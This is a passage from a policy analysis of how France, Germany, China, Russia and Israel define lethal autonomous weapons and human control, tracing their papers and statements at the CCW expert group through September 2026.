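The word "partially" appears only in the English translation. The French term means that a weapon contains some autonomy, without suggesting that it has less than another weapon. The official translation also uses "control" for two different French terms. The French opinion describes the second class as staying under *maîtrise de l'humain*, which is closer to human mastery or command, and elsewhere uses *contrôle*, which in French often means checking or supervision.

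Under the French definition, a weapon that a commander sends to hunt radars for two hours within an area 20 km across is partially autonomous, because the commander has assessed the situation and set the framework, and the weapon only selects which radars to hit. This is true even if nobody can recall the weapon. But if it could extend its search outside that area without human approval after finding no radars, it would be fully autonomous and France would refuse it.

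Other official definitions draw the line elsewhere. Under American policy, the first version of this weapon would count as autonomous, not partially autonomous. It would also count as autonomous under a July 2020 report by two French members of parliament, Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, which defined LAWS as weapons that choose and engage a target on their own in a changing environment. Two French official bodies had therefore defined the same acronym differently within a year, and only one of their definitions covers the radar weapon.

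The committee did not want the distinction to depend only on soldiers using the weapon properly. It admitted that commanders might sometimes find it acceptable to override a weapon's specifications to gain an advantage. A weapon kept within its specifications only by its users' choice is poorly protected against that temptation. The committee therefore wanted technical and organisational safeguards, such as certification or a design that prevents the weapon from operating outside its framework.

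Some weapons fall outside both classes. The committee treated an underwater mine that detects a warship as a simple automatic mechanism, because one main sensor triggers one reaction. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) likewise proposed that international rules leave out automated, remotely piloted and "non-lethal" systems.

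### What France asks of its commanders

The committee rejects fully autonomous weapons partly on French constitutional grounds. The state must be free to dispose of its armed forces, and a weapon that rewrites its own mission would take away some of that freedom. It would also break the chain of command. Both objections would hold even if every attack complied with IHL. The committee also objects that such a weapon would give no assurance of that compliance and would offend against soldiers' honour and dignity.

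For partially autonomous weapons the committee set several conditions:

- Commanders give the weapon a framework for each mission, with a target, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement.
- Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it. In an emergency it must still explicitly approve any new framework.
- One weapon may not give another a mission that departs from the original framework, unless the chain of command has approved it first.
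- The armed forces specify when a weapon may go on learning during a mission.
- Mechanisms keep the weapon's use under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary".
- Specialists check the weapon's legality and performance throughout its life, and everyone from political leaders to operators receives training.

These conditions are more specific than Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", and the rule about one weapon tasking another would apply to swarms whose members assign each other tasks. But the committee set no maximum size for the framework, so one 200 km across would qualify. The words "if necessary" also allow a weapon with no off switch.

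The opinion is advisory, and the ministry promised to study it before commenting. In the meantime, according to the trade site ActuIA, the ministry again condemned "any desire to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapon systems", which it defined in almost the same way as the committee, as systems that can change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework set at the start.

### A class with almost nothing in it

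The French armed forces' doctrine centre said fully autonomous systems "do not yet exist". The Defence Ethics Committee noted that the doctrine centre and French diplomats both meant "an extreme level" of autonomy, with no subordination or human control.

The committee insisted that no machine makes its own rules, because people always write the software, including any rule that lets the machine disregard the others. Some experts therefore regard a weapon that can "modify its own programming" as a contradiction in terms. If people authorised the change, the weapon was following its programming all along. Taken strictly, this argument means that no weapon could ever belong to the first class. The committee avoided this by defining the class as weapons *programmed* to be able to change their rules, so a weapon can qualify even though a human wrote the rule permitting the change.

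Armies have little reason to want a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The Assemblée nationale report of July 2020 concluded, under the heading "Ni Rambo, ni Terminator", that such a weapon was of no operational interest to the French forces. Commanders do not want soldiers or machines that choose their own missions. The report expected more autonomous lethal weapons "in the near future", but these would still fit into a chain of command.

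Still, the committee thought that somebody could build a fully autonomous weapon in the medium term, and that terrorist groups or hostile states might try. It wanted French research to continue partly so that the armed forces could defend themselves against such weapons.

### Germany's "framework of human control"

German governments wrote a similar refusal into their coalition agreements. The 2018 agreement rejected autonomous weapons that are *der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen* (removed from human power of disposal) and promised to seek a worldwide ban. The 2021 agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are *vollständig* (completely) removed from human power of disposal. The added adverb narrowed the refusal, because it no longer covers a weapon over which people keep some small power.

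Germany's usual phrase in Geneva is "framework of human control". In a working paper for the CCW parties, Germany (2024) called it "paramount" that states develop, deploy and use any weapon only within such a framework. It also promised to work towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems".

Germany (2025) explained the phrase in a submission to the UN secretary-general. The framework consists of "technologically possible steps and actions" that set clear boundaries within which a weapon's algorithm may operate. IHL is central to those boundaries, and the context of use matters. Control in this sense "implies not only technical control but also an element of judgment". Germany therefore treats judgment as part of control, whereas the United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control".

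This is indirect control, so the radar mission fits the German phrase well. The explanation is strict on one point, because Germany considers an effective framework necessary for any weapon to comply with IHL. A weapon without effective boundaries would fail even if its commander had thought carefully about the attack. But "technologically possible" weakens the requirement when a designer could have added a radio link and chose not to, because "possible" could refer to the technology in general or to the weapon as built.

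Since 2025 the German armed forces have been buying loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target. Germany's wording does not rule them out. If an operator confirms each target, the drone does not meet the usual description of an autonomous weapon. If software picks the target, an enforced search area and a narrow target profile could provide the "clear boundaries". Germany would have to refuse a drone that could ignore those limits, but manufacturers have little reason to sell one. The framework gives no figure for how large the area may be or how reliably the software must recognise a tank, which are the harder questions.

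Germany has also accepted varied wording. It endorsed the American Political Declaration, with its "responsible human chain of command and control", and the Seoul blueprint, with its "appropriate human involvement". It also follows NATO principles that include "appropriate human-machine interaction", and in February 2025 it joined the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems. In 2024 it told the other CCW parties that there was broad agreement on substance, "whatever language countries choose". This proved optimistic, as the United States rejected "human control" in the same forum sixteen months later.

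### From national policy to two tiers

France and Germany first set out the two-tier division jointly in September 2021, in their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies*. Under the outline, states would renounce weapons operating "completely outside human chain of command and control". As in the American declaration, "control" here means control by the military hierarchy, so the test was mainly whether anyone in that hierarchy was responsible for the weapon.

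Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) reworded the sentence to list human control separately from the chain of command. States would commit to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". For other lethal weapons with autonomy, states would have to retain "appropriate human control" throughout their life cycle.

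The second tier of this paper is much longer than the first. It would require:

- **During development,** tests of the weapon's reliability and predictability, and a legal review.
- **Before an attack,** a precise framework for the mission, with its objective and types of target, and limits of space and time that "may vary according to the situation and context".
- **During use,** human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, human approval for any substantial change to the mission, communication links, and the ability to deactivate the weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible".
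- **Afterwards,** reviews of what the weapon did, ways to report violations, investigations and prosecutions.

Throughout, people need "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably, and those responsible must understand it well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it later.

If "unless technically not feasible" qualifies only the ability to deactivate, every weapon in the second tier needs a communication link, and the radar weapon without one would break the rules. If the exception also covers the link, the same weapon may comply. The semicolon between the two items favours the stricter reading. But it would make little sense to require a link on a weapon that is exempt from the deactivation requirement because it cannot receive a signal.

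In March 2024 Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway submitted a fuller version. France (2024) attached most of it to its reply to the UN secretary-general. Finland, which had also signed the 2022 paper, sent the secretary-general a two-tier proposal that used different nouns. The United Nations published both replies in the same collection.

| Text | Words for the first tier | Words for the second tier |
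|---|---|---|
| France and Germany, 2021 | "completely outside human chain of command and control" | "appropriate/sufficient human control" |
| Seven states, 2022 | "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" | "appropriate human control" |
| Seven states, 2024 | The 2022 words, plus three other grounds for prohibition | "human control at all times, in all circumstances" |
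| France, 2024 | The 2022 words, plus the same three grounds | "sufficient human control" |
| Finland, 2024 | "without any form of human involvement" and outside a human chain of command | "appropriate levels of human involvement" |

France says that for control to be "sufficient", people must make informed decisions about using the weapon and have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that force is lawful. These requirements closely match the first two components of meaningful human control in Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 paper, and both describe judgment. The power to limit the weapon appears afterwards, in a list of things people must be able to do, such as defining the mission's limits and approving substantial changes. That list begins with the words "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". Since no rule of IHL expressly requires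 human control, a reluctant government could argue that the list adds nothing to its duties.

### How little control is enough

The more kinds of human activity a government accepts as control, the fewer weapons count as "completely outside" it and so fall in the first tier. In the second tier of their paper, the seven states accepted limits of space and time as a way to keep control. A weapon with any such limit is therefore hard to place in the first tier, even if the limit is very loose.

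Because of the word "and", the standard could be read as prohibiting only weapons that are outside both human control and a responsible chain of command. On that reading, a signed order from a general who knew that nobody could limit the weapon would be enough to make it acceptable. The 2024 paper reduced this uncertainty by defining the prohibited weapons as systems that set their own objectives or modify their programme or mission "without any human validation". It also proposed prohibiting weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control as IHL requires.

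Four versions of the radar weapon show the difference.

| Radar weapon | Under the 2022 words | Under the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km box, two hours, no radio link | Second tier, because a commander set limits | Second tier |
| 200 km box, two hours, no radio link | Second tier, for the same reason | Second tier, unless nobody could anticipate or limit its effects |
| No enforced boundary or time limit, launched on a general's order | Unclear, because it is outside control but inside the chain of command | Probably prohibited, because nobody can limit its effects |
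| Can redraw its own box without approval | Unclear, because people set the first box | Prohibited |

The ground concerning effects is the most useful of these additions because it could apply to weapons that armies might actually build, but its wording has already varied. France's full submission refers to effects that "cannot be limited, anticipated and controlled", so failing any one of the three is enough. The shorter version that the United Nations printed uses "or" instead of "and", which a government could read as requiring a weapon to fail all three.

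A state can also keep the two tiers but put far more weapons in the first. Ireland's 2024 reply, in the same UN collection, would prohibit autonomous weapons that are not sufficiently predictable, controllable or understandable, or that select targets without "the necessary degree of human control" to ensure compliance with IHL. Ireland also wanted people to be able to intervene, interrupt and deactivate a weapon throughout its life cycle. The first radar weapon in the table would not meet this requirement, because nobody can reach it after launch. States that agree on two tiers can therefore still disagree about which weapons belong in the first. China, too, separates a narrow class of unacceptable weapons from the rest.

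### Is the first tier already the law?

Supporters of the two-tier approach have themselves provided evidence for the first criticism. In 2022 the seven states asked governments to recognise that weapons that cannot comply with IHL are "de facto prohibited", and "therefore" that weapons completely outside human control are unlawful. If the second statement follows from the first, the ban forbids nothing new. A report published by PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, more directly describes weapons that kill without any meaningful human control as "prohibited by international law as it stands now". Finland and Ireland also hold that existing law prohibits weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

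One reply is that not all governments draw this conclusion. In 2011 British military planners thought that an aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors could be "entirely legal". A written rule would turn a disputed inference into an obligation that a government could no longer escape by reading the law of war differently. "De facto" is an odd choice for this purpose because it describes what happens in practice, and the dispute is about what the law forbids.

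The ban would also apply earlier than the duties that govern attacks, because under the 2022 paper states would promise not to "develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use" the weapons. That promise would add most for states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States and Türkiye, because they are not bound by the protocol's duty to review the legality of new weapons.

These replies justify writing the rule down, but they do not broaden it. A government that thinks existing law is too permissive gets little from the first tier and has to rely on the controls in the second, which do more than restate the law. For instance, they would require human approval when a mission changes substantially.

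### A ban on weapons nobody plans

The second criticism is that nobody intends to build a weapon that fits the term "fully autonomous". The French sources largely concede this about their own armed forces, so France gives up little by making the promise, much as Britain did with its old pledge about machines that understand their commander's intent. People who hear "France has renounced killer robots" may not realise that the radar weapon is still permitted.

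France can answer that a ban is easiest to agree before anyone owns the weapon. The CCW parties did this in 1995, when they adopted a protocol against blinding lasers before armies had brought them into general use. The French line could also matter even if nobody sets out to build a fully autonomous weapon. To make a weapon more useful, engineers might let a drone move its search area when it loses its radio link, or let a swarm share out new targets. Either feature could cross the line if commanders had not approved the change. With a clear rule, engineers would know to keep such features within the framework.

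That answer holds at the edge of the framework, but most of the practical questions arise inside it, where the weapon searches a large area or has trouble telling a military vehicle from a civilian one. Some French commentary has moved towards these questions. The think tank FMES (2025) argued that the debate concentrates too heavily on lethal autonomous weapons and should extend to other systems and to the roles of people and technology in the decision chain. The Defence Ethics Committee had already widened its own work. Its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) set out nine principles and twelve guidelines for military AI in general, including the software that the 2021 opinion had left aside because it only supports human decisions.

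### France and Germany in the 2026 sessions

France made five or more statements in the expert group's March session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by researchers who work with the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Germany is not listed among the countries that made that many, but it had another channel of influence. It reported in 2025 that it was coordinating the positions of several states in the "two-tier group".

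On 3 September, when the chair circulated a revised report, the French delegate told the group that France could "live with this text as it stands" and asked others to be equally flexible, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate also reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. In 2024 France had supported a binding new CCW protocol. The two positions are compatible, because a government can accept looser wording in a list of elements when it expects to refine it in later negotiations. The risk for France is that states that want no treaty will treat the list as final.

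Switzerland's delegate was more explicit that day, saying that the text had to keep "the essential logic of the two-tier approach", with clear prohibitions of some systems and effective regulation of others. On a first reading, the delegate thought it did. The adopted text kept the structure that France and Germany had promoted since 2021, although the wording of its prohibitions is different.

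## China: human control and the narrow class of unacceptable weapons

China, like France and Germany, wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It calls the human role "human control". It would prohibit an even narrower class of weapons than France would, because a weapon must have five features at once to qualify.

China once objected to the language of control. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), it dismissed both "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. It doubted that autonomous weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians and called them "incapable of proportionate decisions". It thought national legal reviews could not solve these problems, because they vary from state to state and have no binding force. It therefore supported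 a binding protocol like the one against blinding lasers.

### The five features

China defined LAWS in an April 2018 working paper. Within days, Kania (2018) quoted and criticised the definition in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The right-hand column of the table gives one way a weapon could lack each feature in the definition.

| Feature | China's words in 2018 | What takes a weapon out of the class |
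|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "lethality" | A payload that only jams equipment |
| Full autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | A person who intervenes at any point in the task |
| No termination | "once started there is no way to terminate the device" | An abort command |
| Indiscriminate effect | Kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | A target profile that excludes some objects |
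| Evolution | Expands its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations" | Software that stays fixed after launch |

An armed drone would have all five features if it operated on its own, attacked anything that moved, did not respond to any signal from its base and learned tactics its designers never foresaw. If it were then given a receiver that let an operator switch it off, it would no longer belong to the class of unacceptable weapons, although it would still attack anything that moved. This would be true even if nobody was watching the drone or knew enough to decide when to switch it off. The drone would still be unlawful, because IHL forbids indiscriminate attacks, but a ban based on the five features would not cover it.

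Kania immediately pointed out that a failsafe for shutting a weapon down after a malfunction would be enough to keep the weapon out of the class. Another weakness of the definition is that no army is likely to order a weapon that strikes regardless of the target or develops beyond what its commanders expect, because either behavior would be a defect.

On 13 April 2018, a few days after submitting the paper, the Chinese delegation told the expert group that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) added China to its list of states calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26. China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the list. But the delegation stressed that the proposed ban was "limited to use only", so states could still develop and produce the weapons. The protocol on blinding lasers has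 a similar gap, because it forbids using and transferring the lasers but not developing them.

### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats the five features almost word for word, but now uses them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It suggests that states could prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics" and regulate the "acceptable" ones. Elsewhere the paper describes the characteristics of unacceptable weapons as "not limited to" these five, but it names no others. Further characteristics could shrink the class if a weapon had to have them as well as the five, or enlarge it if a weapon could have them instead.

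China said acceptable weapons "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". It explained that people can use these weapons in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and can suspend them "at any time". It added that the weapons comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The requirement that a weapon can be suspended at any time is demanding. Directive 3000.09 does not impose it on all American weapons, and the French committee asked for emergency deactivation only "if necessary". Taken literally, the requirement would rule out a sensor-fused shell, which nobody can stop after firing. Some weapons therefore fit neither of the two descriptions.

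| Weapon | Has all five features? | Fits the description of "acceptable"? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone that attacks anything that moves | Yes | No |
| The same drone with an off switch | No | No, because it cannot comply with IHL |
| Radar-hunting weapon with a working radio link | No | Yes, if it complies with IHL |
| Radar-hunting weapon with no radio link | No, because it looks for particular targets | No, because nobody can suspend it |

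China presented its two categories as a way to classify all autonomous weapons, but the second and fourth weapons fit neither. Classifying them by the five features would put both in the regulated group, even though they don't meet that group's description. If the description is used instead, China's paper gives a reason to reject far more weapons than it proposed to ban.

For the acceptable group China asked for:

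- restraint in research and development
- "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life, taking account of its characteristics and surroundings
- "comprehensive and systematic training" for the people who develop and use the weapons
- measures to reduce risk, with "tiered and categorized regulation"
- international ethical norms, which states could draw up as a priority.

The list sets no limit on where or how long a weapon may operate. China also wrote that countries should choose "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" according to their national situation. The two-tier paper that seven European states wrote in the same year also let limits vary with context, but it required commanders to set limits of space and time for every mission.

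### What "control" means in China's papers

In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, which set out the phrase that Chinese diplomats have used ever since. The paper states that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The second requirement is softer than the 2022 wording, since a state can make an effort and fail. The paper also calls for treating humans as the "final subject of responsibility".

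China repeated the phrase about control in its April 2025 submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The Chinese text, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, is slightly more definite than the English. It calls for ensuring 由人控制相关武器系统, literally that "people control the relevant weapon systems". The characters 由人 ("by people") specify that people must do the controlling, so a machine that regulates itself would not be enough.

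The same document says that AI should be 可控, "controllable". A weapon can be controllable while nobody is controlling it. The drone in the example is controllable if it has an off switch, but people control it only if somebody is in a position to use the switch or has set limits that hold without the switch. Neither language version specifies how much control people need, or which weapon systems are "relevant".

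China's arms control white paper of November 2025, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, added that the purpose of human control is "to prevent unauthorized actions". It says that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control and that humans should take the ultimate responsibility. A commander might want this kind of control to make sure that no weapon acts without permission. It protects civilians only if the permission is lawful and narrow enough. The white paper deals with IHL in a separate sentence.

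The Chinese papers of 2021, 2022 and 2025 use the phrase "human control" without "meaningful", and in 2016 China rejected the full phrase as vague. Western commentators sometimes make the Chinese position sound closer to the campaigners' demand than it is. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), for example, Gerald Mako writes that China has insisted on "Meaningful Human Control".

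### The statement of September 2026

When the expert group debated the human role on 1 September 2026, the Chinese delegate said that human control should be "a core element" of the provision. The delegate called human judgment very important but said it was "embedded in the control" that humans have over weapons. On this view, a separate reference to judgment adds little, because controlling a weapon already involves judging how to use it. The delegate spoke mostly through an interpreter, so single words in the automatic United Nations transcript are less certain than in a written paper.

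The US delegation had argued the opposite in 2018, using the example of an operator who fires by reflex. China's view holds only if "control" means informed control. Germany states that its concept of control includes judgment, but China has not defined control this way.

The chair's new draft had "control and human judgment". To help bridge the differences, the Chinese delegate supported a return to "human judgment and control", as Pakistan, Mexico and African states wanted. The older wording put judgment first, but it also applied "human" to both nouns. The delegate also wanted to keep a statement that control need not be constant, because battlefields differ. The 2022 phrase "always under human control" evidently does not require someone to supervise at every moment.

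The delegate then went through the draft's practical measures and tried to loosen each of them:

- **Responsible chain of command.** China had repeatedly objected to "responsible" as a subjective judgment. The delegate was now willing to accept the word, but said that countries understand it differently and that there could be no "uniform standard". The delegate also described legal obligations as "internal affairs" and asked the chair to cut the end of the paragraph, apparently including the reference to a human assessment of those obligations.
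- **Limits on the weapon's effects.** The delegate called the wording on scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the types of targets. Whether a use is legitimate, the delegate argued, depends on distinction and on what the transcript calls "prevention", probably meaning precautions. Armies can meet those principles differently in different battles.
- **Changes to the mission.** The delegate feared that the draft's rule on human approval of substantial changes would amount to constant human control and exclude "reliable authorization", which seems to mean permission that people give in advance.
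- **Deactivation.** The delegate noted that some small weapons deactivate themselves after losing their connection. For this item the delegate read out new text in English, under which "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed" during development.

China objected to the word "responsible" as subjective, although in its own papers it repeatedly asks countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". It may accept the word there because those papers set out political expectations, whereas the draft listed measures that other states might later treat as duties.

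The argument about limits has some merit, because duration and area alone do not settle whether an attack is legal. A two-hour search over open sea may be safe, while a two-minute search of a crowded street may be unlawful. But the draft set no maximum area or duration, as the ICRC's delegate had pointed out earlier that afternoon. It only called for people to be able to limit them. If a commander sends a weapon to hunt radars, the Chinese edit would keep the limit on target type but drop the limits on area and duration. The commander would still have to take precautions under IHL, but the text would no longer name the two limits that matter most when the weapon might mistake a civilian radar for a military one.

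Advance authorisation could matter even more. France refuses weapons that can move outside their framework without human approval. If a commander could approve all such departures before launch, a weapon might change its own search area and still count as under human control.

The deactivation text is also weaker than China's own 2022 description of acceptable weapons. A weapon that shuts itself down when it loses its signal may be safer than one that keeps flying, but no human can suspend it once the signal is lost. The phrase "as needed" lets the state that builds the weapon decide whether it needs an off switch.

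### How a stronger noun can come with weaker duties

On some of the measures, the United States wanted stricter rules than China in September, even though it had rejected "human control" that March and "control" ordinarily demands more than "judgment".

| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human control at the core, with judgment inside it | Judgment, which control puts into effect |
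| Limits on scale, duration and area | Delete them and keep types of targets | Keep them and add changes of time and place |
| Assessment before an attack | Apparently delete the human assessment of legal obligations | Always assess the expected effects, including harm to civilians |
| Substantial changes to the mission | Objected to the human authorisation rule | Objected to the same rule |
| Deactivation | Build it in "as needed" | Deactivate, where feasible, a weapon that no longer serves its purpose |

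A word such as "control" names a result, and it binds a government only if outsiders can tell whether the government has achieved that result. Limits on area and time help, because outsiders can ask what the limits were and whether the weapon stayed within them. If each country chooses its own measures, it can declare that its weapons are under human control, and nobody has an agreed test for disputing the claim.

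China's view that control includes judgment makes checking even harder. A commander who studies intelligence about the area and one who only holds an off switch might both claim to exercise control. The United States distinguishes control from judgment, so it at least has to say what people assess and what they then do, though its wording is loose elsewhere, such as "to the extent feasible".

### Room to develop, or a ban states could agree on?

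Many Western analysts think China chose a narrow definition to leave itself free to develop autonomous weapons. Kania observed that China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day that China called for a ban. The Chinese military already had a broader definition. A 2011 dictionary of military terms described an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets, and did not require it to be unstoppable or indiscriminate.

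Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, reported significant investment in robotics and swarming, though the weapons' sophistication was hard to judge. By March 2026 a state-owned company was demonstrating Atlas, a system in which one operator directed up to 96 fixed-wing drones. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), the company claimed that the drones could tell targets apart, divide up tasks and carry out precision strikes autonomously. The proposed ban applies only to weapons that strike "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", so it would not cover a swarm that tells targets apart.

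These programmes show that China is building weapons outside its prohibited class, but not that it defined the class to protect them. The United States and Britain develop autonomous weapons too. China's own statements are better evidence of its motives. In 2022 it warned that general prohibitions or restrictions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries", and the 2025 white paper says that China "advances its military intelligence", meaning the use of AI in its forces, while promising not to join an arms race. China is therefore open about wanting some room to develop military AI. Analysts and Chinese diplomats disagree about whether preserving that room is the main purpose of the definition.

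China says a narrow definition makes agreement possible. In its 2022 paper, it argued that much of the technology also has civilian uses, and that broader discussions would raise more concerns and make "any outcome" harder to reach. It added that a weapon with autonomy in only some stages of an attack is not necessarily indiscriminate. In its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW parties, China again asked for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns".

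Some of China's conduct fits this account. In November 2025 it abstained on a UN resolution that urged completion of the elements of an instrument, while the United States and Russia voted against it. A year later the Singaporean broadcaster CNA named those two countries, but not China, as examples of the arms producers whose opposition had weakened the review conference's outcome. Kania also doubted that the Chinese military would release fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield, because its command culture is centralised and it is reluctant to give even its officers much autonomy. If Kania is right, the Chinese government has its own reasons to insist that people control weapons.

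Other evidence suggests the opposite. China supported a binding protocol in 2016 to "fill the legal gap", but by October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating one only "when the conditions are mature". Under the consensus rule, China can decide for itself when that is. Mako notes that China kept its cumulative test unchanged through the 2025 sessions, by which time many states had proposed broader prohibitions. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) found "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of the human role.

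The evidence that the definition leaves China plenty of room is therefore stronger than the evidence about why China chose it. Both explanations could also be true, since a government may want firm control over its own weapons and little outside control over how it achieves this. A fair test of China's account would be to propose a binding rule that people must be able to suspend every permitted autonomous weapon at any time. China wrote that condition itself in 2022, but in September 2026 it asked for "as needed" instead.

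## Russia, Israel, India and Türkiye: no separate standard of human control

China's arguments in Geneva are mostly about how a state exercises human control. Russia, Israel, India and Türkiye also dispute its legal status. To differing degrees, they hold that IHL already governs autonomous weapons and that human control is a way to comply with it rather than a separate rule. The United States and Australia agree with much of this. On 1 September 2026, Australia's delegate called control and human judgment "a means to comply" with IHL, according to the United Nations transcript.

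Three different claims often appear together under this heading:

- No new rule is needed, because existing law already covers these weapons.
- No common rule is possible, because the right kind of control differs too much between weapons, battles and states.
- No rule should name a human role, because the law should demand a lawful attack and leave armies to work out how to achieve it.

A government can hold one of these positions without the others. It might even think existing law is enough because that law already requires a human decision.

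### Russia: control in whatever form each state chooses

Russia has repeatedly endorsed human control since its 2019 working paper on the military uses of LAWS, *Потенциальные возможности и ограничения военного применения смертоносных автономных систем вооружений*. In that paper, it called human control "an important limiting factor" and wrote that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and, if necessary, deactivate the weapon. It left the forms of control to each state, as it still does.

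As worded, the sentence about intervention sets a strict requirement. A weapon that searches for radars for two hours with no radio link would not meet it. But Russia did not specify that people must run the "upper-level control system", so that system could be another machine. In September 2026, the Czech delegate warned against a similar arrangement, saying that indirect control must not mean handing legal judgment to "another autonomous system".

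In its 2024 reply to the UN secretary-general, Russia listed eight ways to exercise control. Other governments also list some of these, such as limits on targets, time and area, and timely intervention. Others are greater reliability, realistic testing, operator training, and control over how factories make the weapon's parts and armies dispose of them. Russia did not say how many of the eight a state needs. An army could therefore claim to control a radar weapon because it had inspected the factory carefully, although the inspection would not limit where the weapon searches.

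In a June paper, the Russian Federation (2026) repeated most of this list as "possible methods" but left out the separate sentence about what a weapon's control system should allow. The paper covers military AI in general, so the omission may not mean that Russia has dropped the idea.

Russia defines LAWS so narrowly that few weapons qualify. Its definition covers "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". The sensor-fused shell is ordnance, so it is excluded whatever its sensors do. In 2019 Russia also excluded drones, which it called "a particular case of highly automated systems", so a radar-hunting aircraft would not qualify either. A ground robot might, unless setting its search area counts as involvement by the operator. The Russian Federation (2018) said that no LAWS were in operation, and gave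 this as one reason the expert group's discussions were "divorced from reality".

Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". Its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) described this phrase and "form and degree of human involvement" as "generally not relevant to the law" and likely to politicise the talks. In its June 2026 paper, Russia made a similar complaint about "responsible" uses of military AI, asking who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use is responsible.

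That is a fair question, since "meaningful" is vague. But Russia's alternative has the same problem because each state would judge its own controls, as under China's approach. The phrase "human control", which Russia endorses, is also no more a term of IHL than "meaningful human control".

Russia's 2019 paper also argued that LAWS could reduce harm caused by an operator's errors, mental state and "ethical, religious or moral stance". It thus treated a person's moral views as a possible source of harm, whereas the campaign group Article 36 had treated a person's moral agency as something the law depends on.

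### Russia's edits in September 2026

According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, the Russian delegate wanted to cut the draft's condition that people use an attack's anticipated effects to determine that it will comply with IHL. The text would then say only that people exercise control "in accordance with applicable IHL". Speaking through an interpreter, the delegate argued that IHL does not require human control to include a forecast of the weapon's effects, and asked who would decide afterwards whether the forecast had been correct.

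Existing law largely answers this. The British delegate pointed out that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, to which Russia is a party, already requires judgments about expected effects. Ukraine's delegate added that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had developed the standard of a reasonable military commander. Judges who apply it ask what such a commander would have expected, whether or not the expectation proved correct. In its papers, Russia describes proportionality as a balance between military necessity and "the damage caused", rather than the damage expected.

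The delegate also proposed removing the draft's reference to "those responsible for the use" of the weapon from the sentence on limiting its effects. Under the Russian wording, the scale, targets, duration and area of an operation "can be limited", but no particular person has to be able to limit them.

Russia did, however, accept the draft's call for the ability to deactivate a weapon in a timely manner, which the United States, China and India all tried to loosen. Two days later, according to the United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate called the revised report another step in the right direction.

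Russia has been much less flexible about anything that could lead to a treaty. It voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS in 2023 and 2024, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) confirms, and in November 2026 it helped block a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Israel: a lawful result without a required decision

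Israel's delegate made the fullest argument against a separate standard on the afternoon of 1 September. The delegate admitted that "human judgment and control" need not mean ongoing control, but said that joining the words "strongly invites" that reading. The delegate argued that people can also exercise judgment by designing the system, setting its parameters, planning the mission and activating the weapon. Israel therefore welcomed the change to "control and human judgment".

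The worry is reasonable, but an earlier draft had addressed it without reversing the words, by stating that the phrase did not imply constant direct human control. Norway's delegate preferred that solution because "human" still modified both nouns.

Israel's next proposal went further. Instead of requiring people to "determine" that an attack will comply with IHL, it would have required only that the use of LAWS "will comply with applicable IHL". The delegate argued that IHL does not require a human determination, that requiring one for each use would contradict the idea of indirect control, and that the text should focus on the legal outcome instead of the process. Similarly, instead of requiring human authorisation for substantial changes to a mission, Israel would have ruled out only those made "in a way that would violate IHL".

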